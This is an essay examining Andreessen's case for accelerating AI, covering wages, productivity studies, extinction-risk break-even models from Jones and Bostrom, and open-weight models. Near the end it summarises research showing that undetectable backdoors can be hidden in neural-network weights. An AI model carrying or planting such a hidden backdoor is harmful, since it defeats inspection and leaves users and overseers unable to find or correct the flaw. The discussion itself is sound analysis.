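Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 20 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean two rooms. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every room it cleans, and the person gives up only half a report. Both do better if the machine writes reports, the person cleans rooms, and they trade. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is therefore a real answer to the simple fear that people will have nothing to offer once machines surpass them.

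Andreessen goes further and writes that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Ricardo's theory can't establish this, because it assumes that everyone works and explains only what each should produce.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that a person can live on. If the machine in the example costs $100 an hour to run, it can clean a room for $5, and a person who cleans two rooms an hour can earn at most $10 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $1. That dollar buys as many machine-written reports as the $10 did, because those have also become ten times cheaper. But rent and food prices depend partly on the cost of land and energy, which may not have fallen. American farm horses faced the same problem when tractors arrived. They still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but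 their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. People are in a stronger position than horses because they can own machines, vote and learn new work, but comparative advantage provides none of these protections.

The best reply is that machines will stay scarce. As long as chips and electricity are limited, their owners will use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. This is plausible for some time. But the Manifesto also advocates making intelligence and energy "too cheap to meter", and scarcity would protect people's work less as the world approached that goal.

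Friedman's observation about infinite wants has a similar gap. Endless demand for goods and services creates endless work, but not necessarily for humans, because machines might meet the new demand too.

### Productivity and wages

Andreessen argues that technology must raise wages because it raises productivity. The term covers two different quantities. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers, while the wage in a competitive market depends on what one additional worker contributes. The two can move apart, as becomes clear if we write the average wage as:

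w = s·Y / L

where Y is output, L is the number of workers and s is the share of income that goes to labour. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and labour's share is 60 percent, so that the average wage is $60,000. A new technology then raises output per worker to $120,000. If it helps workers do their existing jobs and the share stays the same, the wage rises to $72,000. But if it takes over so many tasks that labour's share falls to 45 percent, the wage drops to $54,000. Productivity has risen by 20 percent in both cases.

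The historical record supports Andreessen over the long run. But the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then caught up, growing by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker. So industrialisation eventually made British workers much richer, but a person born in 1780 could have reached the end of their working life before that happened.

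*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the disagreement over whether AI will repeat this pattern. Many economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, as they did after earlier inventions. Many AI researchers think that a system able to do most intellectual work could replace people too quickly and too broadly for that to happen, especially when combined with robots. The paper criticises effective accelerationism by name for its "blind faith in markets". O'Neill and colleagues are post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth as a goal, and most other economists would disagree with them. Someone who wants as much growth as possible can still accept their objection about wages.

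### Who gains when prices fall

Techno-optimists answer the worry about distribution by arguing that people gain as consumers even if they do not gain as workers or shareholders. Tim Leunig, a visiting professor at the London School of Economics, made this argument in a Financial Times survey of 94 economists in October 2026. According to UDN's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, he said that new technology spreads its benefits mainly through lower prices, which help everyone by definition. Cheap light, clothing and computing are good evidence for his claim.

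The size of the gain depends on what a person buys and earns, though. A household that spends $2,000 a year on things that AI makes half as expensive saves $1,000. That leaves a family with a secure income better off, but it makes up for only a small part of a lost $40,000 salary. Prices also have to fall for the things people buy. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article by an Oxford researcher, points out that much of a rich economy consists of work such as childcare, care for the elderly, construction and hospitality, where AI may do little to raise productivity.

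The article calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 percent of the British and American economies, total output would rise by "only" 20 percent. But 20 percent over a decade is about 1.8 percent a year, nearly as much as the American economy's current growth of about 2 percent. The point about care work is still a good reason to doubt forecasts of 10 or 15 percent growth, but not a reason to think AI will matter little.

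Andreessen also replies that markets create the wealth that pays for social welfare, so profits and a safety net do not conflict. A richer country can afford to compensate people who lose from a new technology. But it has to decide to do so through taxes and public spending, and the Manifesto rejects a universal basic income, which is one of the more direct ways of doing it.

### What AI has done for software

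Software is the best place to look for the growth that the Manifesto predicts, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data to identify when each developer began using AI. They compared each AI user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

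The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. Autocomplete increased commits (saved batches of changes to a program) by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (finished versions made available to users) rose by 30 percent.

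Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at each stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a simple case in which the two count equally, production is:

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code raises output by about 24 percent, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent unless people also did more.

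The gains were smaller still for consumers. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has mostly grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may take time to find the good ones; Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. They also could not measure quality directly and did not cover the software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefits may lie.

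This is good evidence that AI raises output, though by far less than the amount of new code suggests. It also points to a tension in the Manifesto, in which Andreessen promises both explosive growth and secure wages. While people remain the bottleneck, growth is limited, but their work stays valuable and their wages have some protection. If AI takes over the remaining human tasks, growth could be much faster, but workers would lose that protection.

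### Jobs for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for effects of AI on employment in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

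Their results do not support claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little.

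To separate replacement from assistance, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people in each occupation use Anthropic's model Claude. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly complemented workers. The wage formula predicts this pattern, although it has appeared in hiring and not in pay.

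The three economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for occupations' education requirements, some of it opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. The evidence so far fits neither the claim that technology never costs jobs nor the claim that AI is destroying them across the economy.

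### AI and the whole economy

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mainly to factors that predate generative AI, and they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

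In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Phil Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a further reason not to credit AI with that rise. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but TFP grew by just 0.07 percent on a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

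Optimists reply that the gains from a major technology arrive late. Companies first have to spend money on buying equipment, training people and reorganising their work, so productivity dips before it rises, in a J-shaped curve. Computers are the usual precedent, since heavy investment in them from the 1970s brought little visible improvement in productivity until the 1990s. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told clients that AI might follow such a curve, and added "Maybe not", according to Fortune (2026). A J-curve is a reasonable hypothesis, but weak early figures aren't evidence for it, because a technology that will never do much would produce them too.

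Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ widely. According to BMO Economics, the US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, leaving output 1 percent higher by 2036. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per hour, but in early 2026 they cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Over ten years, the lower range would raise output per hour by about 10 to 13 percent. BMO Economics notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic estimates.

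Economists can disagree this much even when they use the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and would save about 14.4 percent on each, which gives a total TFP gain of 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel chose higher values, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Nobody can yet observe what AI will be able to do in 2034, so both results depend mostly on the forecasters' assumptions about it.

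Economists on the whole expect larger gains from AI than appear in the current data. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* reports that 54 percent of respondents to the Financial Times survey expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. Overall, respondents forecast growth without mass job losses. These forecasts support the Manifesto's hopes for AI, although the 94 economists surveyed may not represent the profession.

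### Whether faster development is better

Even if the optimists are right about the size of the gains, it would not follow that companies should develop AI as fast as possible or with less regulation. Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared fast and slow development, or strict and loose rules. To support the Manifesto's conclusion, researchers would have to compare places or periods with different rules for AI and count both the benefits and the harms.

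The forecasts allow a rough estimate of the output lost to a delay, leaving aside any lives that earlier AI might save. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, as the CBO expects, then starting a year later leaves output about 0.1 percent lower in each following year. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is $30 billion a year, or about $300 billion over a decade. A delay that removed a 10 percent chance of a $3 trillion disaster would break even. If AI adds a full percentage point a year, the delay costs about $3 trillion over the decade and would break even only if it prevented a disaster of that size that was otherwise certain. Expecting AI to be more powerful therefore strengthens the accelerationists' case, but it also strengthens the case of critics worried about AI safety, because a more powerful technology can do more damage.

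People could also still benefit from existing models if frontier development slowed. Most American firms barely use AI, so much of the near-term gain could come from wider use of the models already available. Newer models do matter, judging by the growing effect of each generation of coding tools, but companies also need time to reorganise their work around them.

Supporters of acceleration can fairly answer that the harm regulation does is hard to see. If a rule stops a company from making a product, nobody can measure how useful that product would have been, whereas accidents and lost jobs are visible. This is a good reason to examine how each proposed rule would affect new products and new competitors. It does not justify speed in general, because the disasters that rules prevent are just as hard to see.

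## The argument that delay costs lives

Andreessen's strongest argument for speed is that people might die during a delay, which the rough estimate of lost output left out. He claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is a form of murder when people die because somebody prevented the AI that would have saved them. He gives no figures and doesn't name a rule or pause that has caused deaths.

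The accusation rests on three premises: AI will prevent many deaths, slowing AI delays that benefit, and preventing a rescue is as bad as killing. 404 Media replied that Andreessen was attacking a strawman, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few people do, but a rule aimed at general-purpose AI might still slow medical research by accident.

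### AI in medicine and on the roads

Andreessen writes that AI can fix "scores of common causes of death", including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Friendly fire is not a common cause of death, but there is now some good evidence for his claim in medicine and driving.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In June 2025, Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising,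 but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial, designed mainly to test safety, was far too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

A much larger trial in Sweden, with about 106,000 women, tested AI that helps radiologists read mammograms. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Finding more cancers should save some lives, although some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm.

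The evidence on driving comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, though the journal is peer-reviewed. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so the study covers too few miles to measure deaths directly. But about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, 2 percent of all deaths, and a similar reduction in serious crashes everywhere would save many of them.

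The empirical premise is therefore plausible, but the evidence supports a much smaller benefit than the end of most disease. AI may also cause deaths in the fields that Andreessen lists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mostly argues for moving quickly, but Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that systems just short of human-level AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons and deploy swarms of armed drones, which would raise the death rate from war and pandemics.

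### Whether slower AI means later cures

None of these three successes came from the powerful general-purpose models that AI safety critics want to slow. Insilico had designed its drug by early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The mammography system reads X-rays, and Waymo grew out of a driving project that Google began in 2009. The March 2023 open letter proposed a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected any of the three.

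An accelerationist can answer that the largest gains are still to come, from general systems able to do research across all of biology. Specialised tools also use the same chips and many of the same methods as the largest models, so a tax on data centres or a limit on chips would affect them too. This is a fair objection to broad rules, and it gives critics a reason to make their proposals narrower.

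Much of the delay in medicine also has nothing to do with how fast AI improves. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a protein to having a molecule worth developing. People first took the drug in late 2021, the results of the 71-patient trial came out in 2025, and the drug still needed larger trials before regulators could approve it. Moderna fixed the design of its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Testing and manufacturing took up the time in between, even though the whole process was extraordinarily fast by normal standards.

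Bostrom doubts that near-human-level AI would quickly reduce mortality, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach many patients. AI could help by picking better candidates, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. But if trials are the bottleneck, a one-year pause in training larger models might delay new cures by much less than a year. In that case, someone who wanted to save lives soon would do better to campaign for faster trials.

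Deploying a technology too hastily can also delay it. In October 2023, the month the Manifesto was published, one of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

### Preventing a rescue and killing

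Murder normally requires an intention to kill. A legislator who votes for safety tests because she fears that AI will kill people intends to prevent deaths, even if she is wrong about the danger. If her mistake is careless and people die because of it, she may deserve blame, but for something closer to negligence than to murder.

Some philosophers deny that killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. James Rachels argued for this in 1975 with two versions of a story. In one, a man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. In the other, he enters the bathroom with the same plan, finds the child already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the man's conduct was equally bad in both versions, and many readers agree. But the man wants the child dead in both, so we can't learn much from the comparison about an official who delays a product out of caution.

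Andreessen's best reply is that regulators stop other people from helping, rather than merely failing to help themselves. Someone who holds back a lifeguard acts worse than a bystander who chooses not to help. But suppose the lifeguard plans to reach the drowning swimmer by driving a speedboat through a crowd of bathers. Stopping him may be right even if the swimmer dies as a result. That depends on how likely he is to save the swimmer and how many others he might kill on the way, and calling the delay "murder" doesn't settle the matter. Any standard strict enough to condemn the regulator would also condemn a developer whose haste killed people.

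### The break-even calculation

According to Statistics Times (2025), which uses the United Nations' 2024 projections, about 63.1 million people would die in 2025. Statistics Times' *World population* gives 8.23 billion people for that year. Suppose that AI could prevent half of all deaths and that a one-year delay postpones this by exactly one year. The delay would then result in about 31.6 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.23 billion people. As a rough estimate, the delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.38 percentage points (31.6 million divided by 8.23 billion), or about 1 in 260.

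More generally, the fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay is:

Δp = k·f·D / N

Here D is the number of deaths a year, N is the number of people alive, f is the share of deaths that AI could prevent, and k is the number of years the delay postpones those benefits.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 63.1 million | 0.77 points |
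| AI prevents half of deaths | 31.6 million | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents half, but the delay postpones cures by only three months | 7.9 million | 0.10 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| AI prevents 85 percent of road deaths and nothing else | 1.0 million | 0.01 points |

A delay leads to the same number of extra deaths whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or all at once. Suppose AI prevents 10 percent of deaths in its first year, 20 percent in the next, and so on up to 50 percent. If it starts a year later, an extra 10 percent of deaths go unprevented in each of five years, which adds up to half a year's deaths. The number would be lower if the final benefit were smaller, or if delaying AI delayed its medical benefits by less time.

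To justify a year's delay, a critic who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent must believe that the extra safety work would remove about a twenty-sixth of that risk. If the risk is 1 percent, the year would have to remove more than a third of it. Someone who regards the risk as negligible, as most supporters of e/acc do, has no reason to accept the delay unless it prevents smaller disasters. So the dispute is mostly about how large the danger is and how much safer AI would become in the extra time, and Andreessen assumes answers to both questions.

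Delay usually looks less harmful when measured in years of life instead of deaths, because most of the people whom medicine saves are old. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports that 17 percent of deaths in 1995 occurred at age 80 or above, and that the share should pass half by the late 2050s. If AI gave ten more years to each person it saved, the delay would mean 316 million lost years of life. Extinction would mean about 329 billion, if people now alive have 40 years left on average. The break-even point then falls to about 0.10 percentage points. But if AI could stop ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the break-even point would return to 0.38.

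Counting future generations changes the answer much more. About 132 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a thousand years, extinction now would prevent 132 billion lives as well as killing everyone alive, so a fall in risk of 0.022 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. Over a million years, the required fall is roughly 1 in 4 million. A longtermist would therefore accept a long delay for a tiny gain in safety, while someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would still require a fall of about 0.38 points.

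All these figures refer to the total risk of extinction, which includes risks other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might protect humanity against other dangers such as engineered diseases. Delaying it would then leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when AI accounts for a large part of it, and to increase it when other risks dominate.

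### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In the simpler of the two models in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises the growth of consumption to g = 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. A planner who wants to maximise expected wellbeing should keep using it as long as:

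δ·v(c) ≤ g

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, another year of AI brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar, and the planner should stop once v reaches 10.

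How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, extra consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. The planner then stops after four and a half years, having made people 57 percent richer at a 4 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent, the planner should never start under either value of γ, because 2 times 6 is more than 10. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

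The other model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when people adopt AI. It also allows AI to halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which using AI is still better than never using it.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
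|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they are "in the same units" as the danger of extinction. This supports Andreessen's argument, since someone who objects to risking everyone's life for wealth may reasonably think differently about risking it for a cure for cancer.

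Giving later years more weight can raise or lower the risk Jones finds acceptable. In the case of infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. That result depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

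Jones's cutoffs compare using AI with never using it, so they don't show that anyone should hurry. With his figures of γ = 2, 10 percent growth and half the death rate, the cutoff is 29 percent, so at a risk of 20 percent, using AI is better than giving it up forever. But if the planner could also wait a year, waiting would be better than using AI now as long as it lowered the risk by more than about 0.26 percentage points. That is close to the result of the simple calculation, although Jones's model also counts the lost growth.

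Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden added this possibility to the model from *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in the code for his results on pauses, and in his corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases. Spending money on safety is another option. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend on reducing the existential risk from AI.

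### Bostrom on when to launch

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom makes the case for speed more carefully than the Manifesto does. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day. If it is developed successfully, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

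Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 years if it didn't kill everyone. If x is the probability that it does, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This holds for any x below 97 percent. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

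Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should launch once the risk has fallen to:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligence. It assumes a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 now and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, and it accounts for how quickly research reduces the risk. The best waiting times in its tables are mostly under ten years unless the risk is very high.

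| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 percent, die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.75 percent of the population a year. Bostrom's rate gives the right average for remaining life, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people face little danger until they are old. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, his formula puts the threshold for launching at a risk of about 19 percent. With the actual death rate, the threshold falls to about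 6 percent, and the best wait from an initial risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to roughly eleven years (somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive).

In Bostrom's later models, if people care less about distant years, the centuries they might gain are worth less, which usually favours waiting. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, that favours launching sooner. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the wait.

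Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 percent, and research lowers it by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best plan in that case is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If people could also speed up its arrival, they should do so and then pause for somewhat longer. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists can cite the first half of that phrase, but a pause before launch contradicts the Manifesto's rejection of "any deceleration".

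The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison obscures an important difference, because a patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while the builders of a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a footnote he cites his 2003 paper, which showed that when future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

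Bostrom's practical warnings about pauses don't depend on the 1,400-year figure. A pause could drive AI development into secret military programmes or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress might be dangerously abrupt once the pause ended. A pause that came too early would make people less willing to accept another when it mattered, and one that politicians kept extending might never end. These are good reasons to prefer a short pause late in development to a long one now. Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which a developer with a clear lead uses some of that lead for extra testing, though he adds that the leading companies are now only a few months apart.

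## How the case for speed becomes a case for open models

The pause that Bostrom considers safest requires a developer with a lead over its rivals, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of that lead. Fast progress does not require publishing weights, since OpenAI and Anthropic have built some of the most capable models very quickly while keeping theirs private. Closed development may even be faster, because a company that has to give its product away has less reason to spend billions on creating it. But open release speeds up other developers, who can start from the published model instead of training their own. Andreessen does not try to work out which effect is larger. His reasons for wanting open models are mostly about who controls AI and how safe it is, and they would apply even if openness slowed progress somewhat.

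### Andreessen's plan

Andreessen ended his June 2023 essay with a five-part plan. Large AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, but the government should not protect them from competition. Startups should have the same freedom and receive no government help. Open-source AI should "freely proliferate", with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". Governments and companies should work together to defend society with AI, and the West should use all its private and public resources to achieve dominance over China in AI.

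Andreessen would have the law leave AI development alone and punish misuse. He points out that hacking, bank theft and making a biological weapon are already crimes, and that lawmakers can ban any harmful uses that are still legal. He thinks a ban on AI itself would fail. Plutonium is hard to get, but AI is "math and code", which anyone can learn from free courses. He argues that stopping its spread would take something like a world government that monitored every computer.

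The essay defends open models as a check on cartels and a help to students and others with little money. In his October statement to the Senate forum, Andreessen added that public scrutiny makes open models safer and that universities depend on them. He also presented American openness as a way to stay ahead of China. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), by his partner at a16z, made the same case to a later session of the forum on 6 December, in places almost word for word.

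### Cartels and competition

Andreessen takes his account of cartels from the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. During Prohibition, religious reformers wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers grew rich because the ban removed their legal competitors. He expects the leading AI companies to use sincere fears about safety in the same way, to obtain rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis, and after which the biggest banks grew bigger. The Act may not have caused that growth, but the general worry is reasonable. A rule that costs every company $5 million a year takes 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

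But how much a rule favours large companies depends on how lawmakers write it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that a16z opposed and the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and to expensive modifications of them. Most startups would never have spent enough to be covered.

Like regulation, the cost of training a model can leave a market with only a few sellers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic speed would need more than 450 years to do them. Few companies can afford enough chips to finish in weeks, regardless of regulation. Open weights help because a startup can build on an existing model without paying to train its own.

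Open models also push prices down. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared what open and closed models cost on hacking exercises that both could solve every time. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. This competition benefits customers as well as anyone who wants to hack real systems.

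Open models can act as a check on cartels only while somebody keeps paying to train them, and a company that releases weights because it suits its business can stop when it no longer does. Meta's Llama models were once the best-known American open weights, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

Andreessen's reply to the worry about inequality also shows that people can have access to AI without the weights. He argues that greed drives the makers of a technology to sell it cheaply to everyone, and his examples are the free chatbots that Microsoft and Google offered in 2023, both closed. An open model adds independence from its developer. That independence matters a great deal if AI becomes "the control layer for everything", as Andreessen expects, and a small group of people would otherwise decide what it may say.

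### Universities

Casado argues that academics lack the money and computing power to train large models, so without open models they couldn't take part in the research. Hardly anyone disputes this. AISI, which has other worries about open weights, notes that some safety research requires them and that one of its own teams relies on them. With the weights, a researcher can record what happens inside a model as it answers, alter parts of the model, and repeat the experiment years later on an identical copy.

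The benefit has limits because weights without the training data and code do not show why a model turned out as it did. The largest models are also hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Much academic work can use smaller or older models, so the needs of universities are a good reason to release some models but a weaker reason to release the most powerful ones.

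### Reading code and reading weights

Casado calls open source software's version of peer review, in which thousands or millions of people "pore over each line" for flaws. Programmers know the idea as Linus's law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the programmer Eric Raymond formulated and named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. It works when people look, but a serious flaw called Heartbleed sat for two years in the public code of OpenSSL, the program that much of the internet used to encrypt its traffic, before researchers found it in 2014. Still, once they found it, they could point to the faulty lines, and the maintainers could publish a correction the same day.

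If a login program contains an instruction to admit anyone who leaves the password blank, a reviewer can read it, see that it is wrong and delete it. A language model's weights contain no such instructions. They are numbers that a fairly short program multiplies and adds, and no single one stands for "refuse to help with a burglary". Each answer depends on billions of weights, and each weight plays a small part in many unrelated answers. Reading one of Kimi K3's parameters every second would take about 89,000 years and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves.

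Inspecting a model may not reveal a flaw, even one planted on purpose. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains certain simple kinds of neural network can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. Their strongest proof does not cover today's language models, but it shows that access to a model's weights is not always enough to find its flaws.

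Correcting a flaw in an open model also differs from correcting one in open-source software. A company that runs a website installs the fix for Heartbleed because the flaw endangers the company. But if a model's flaw is that it will help with a cyberattack, the people who want that help will keep the old version.

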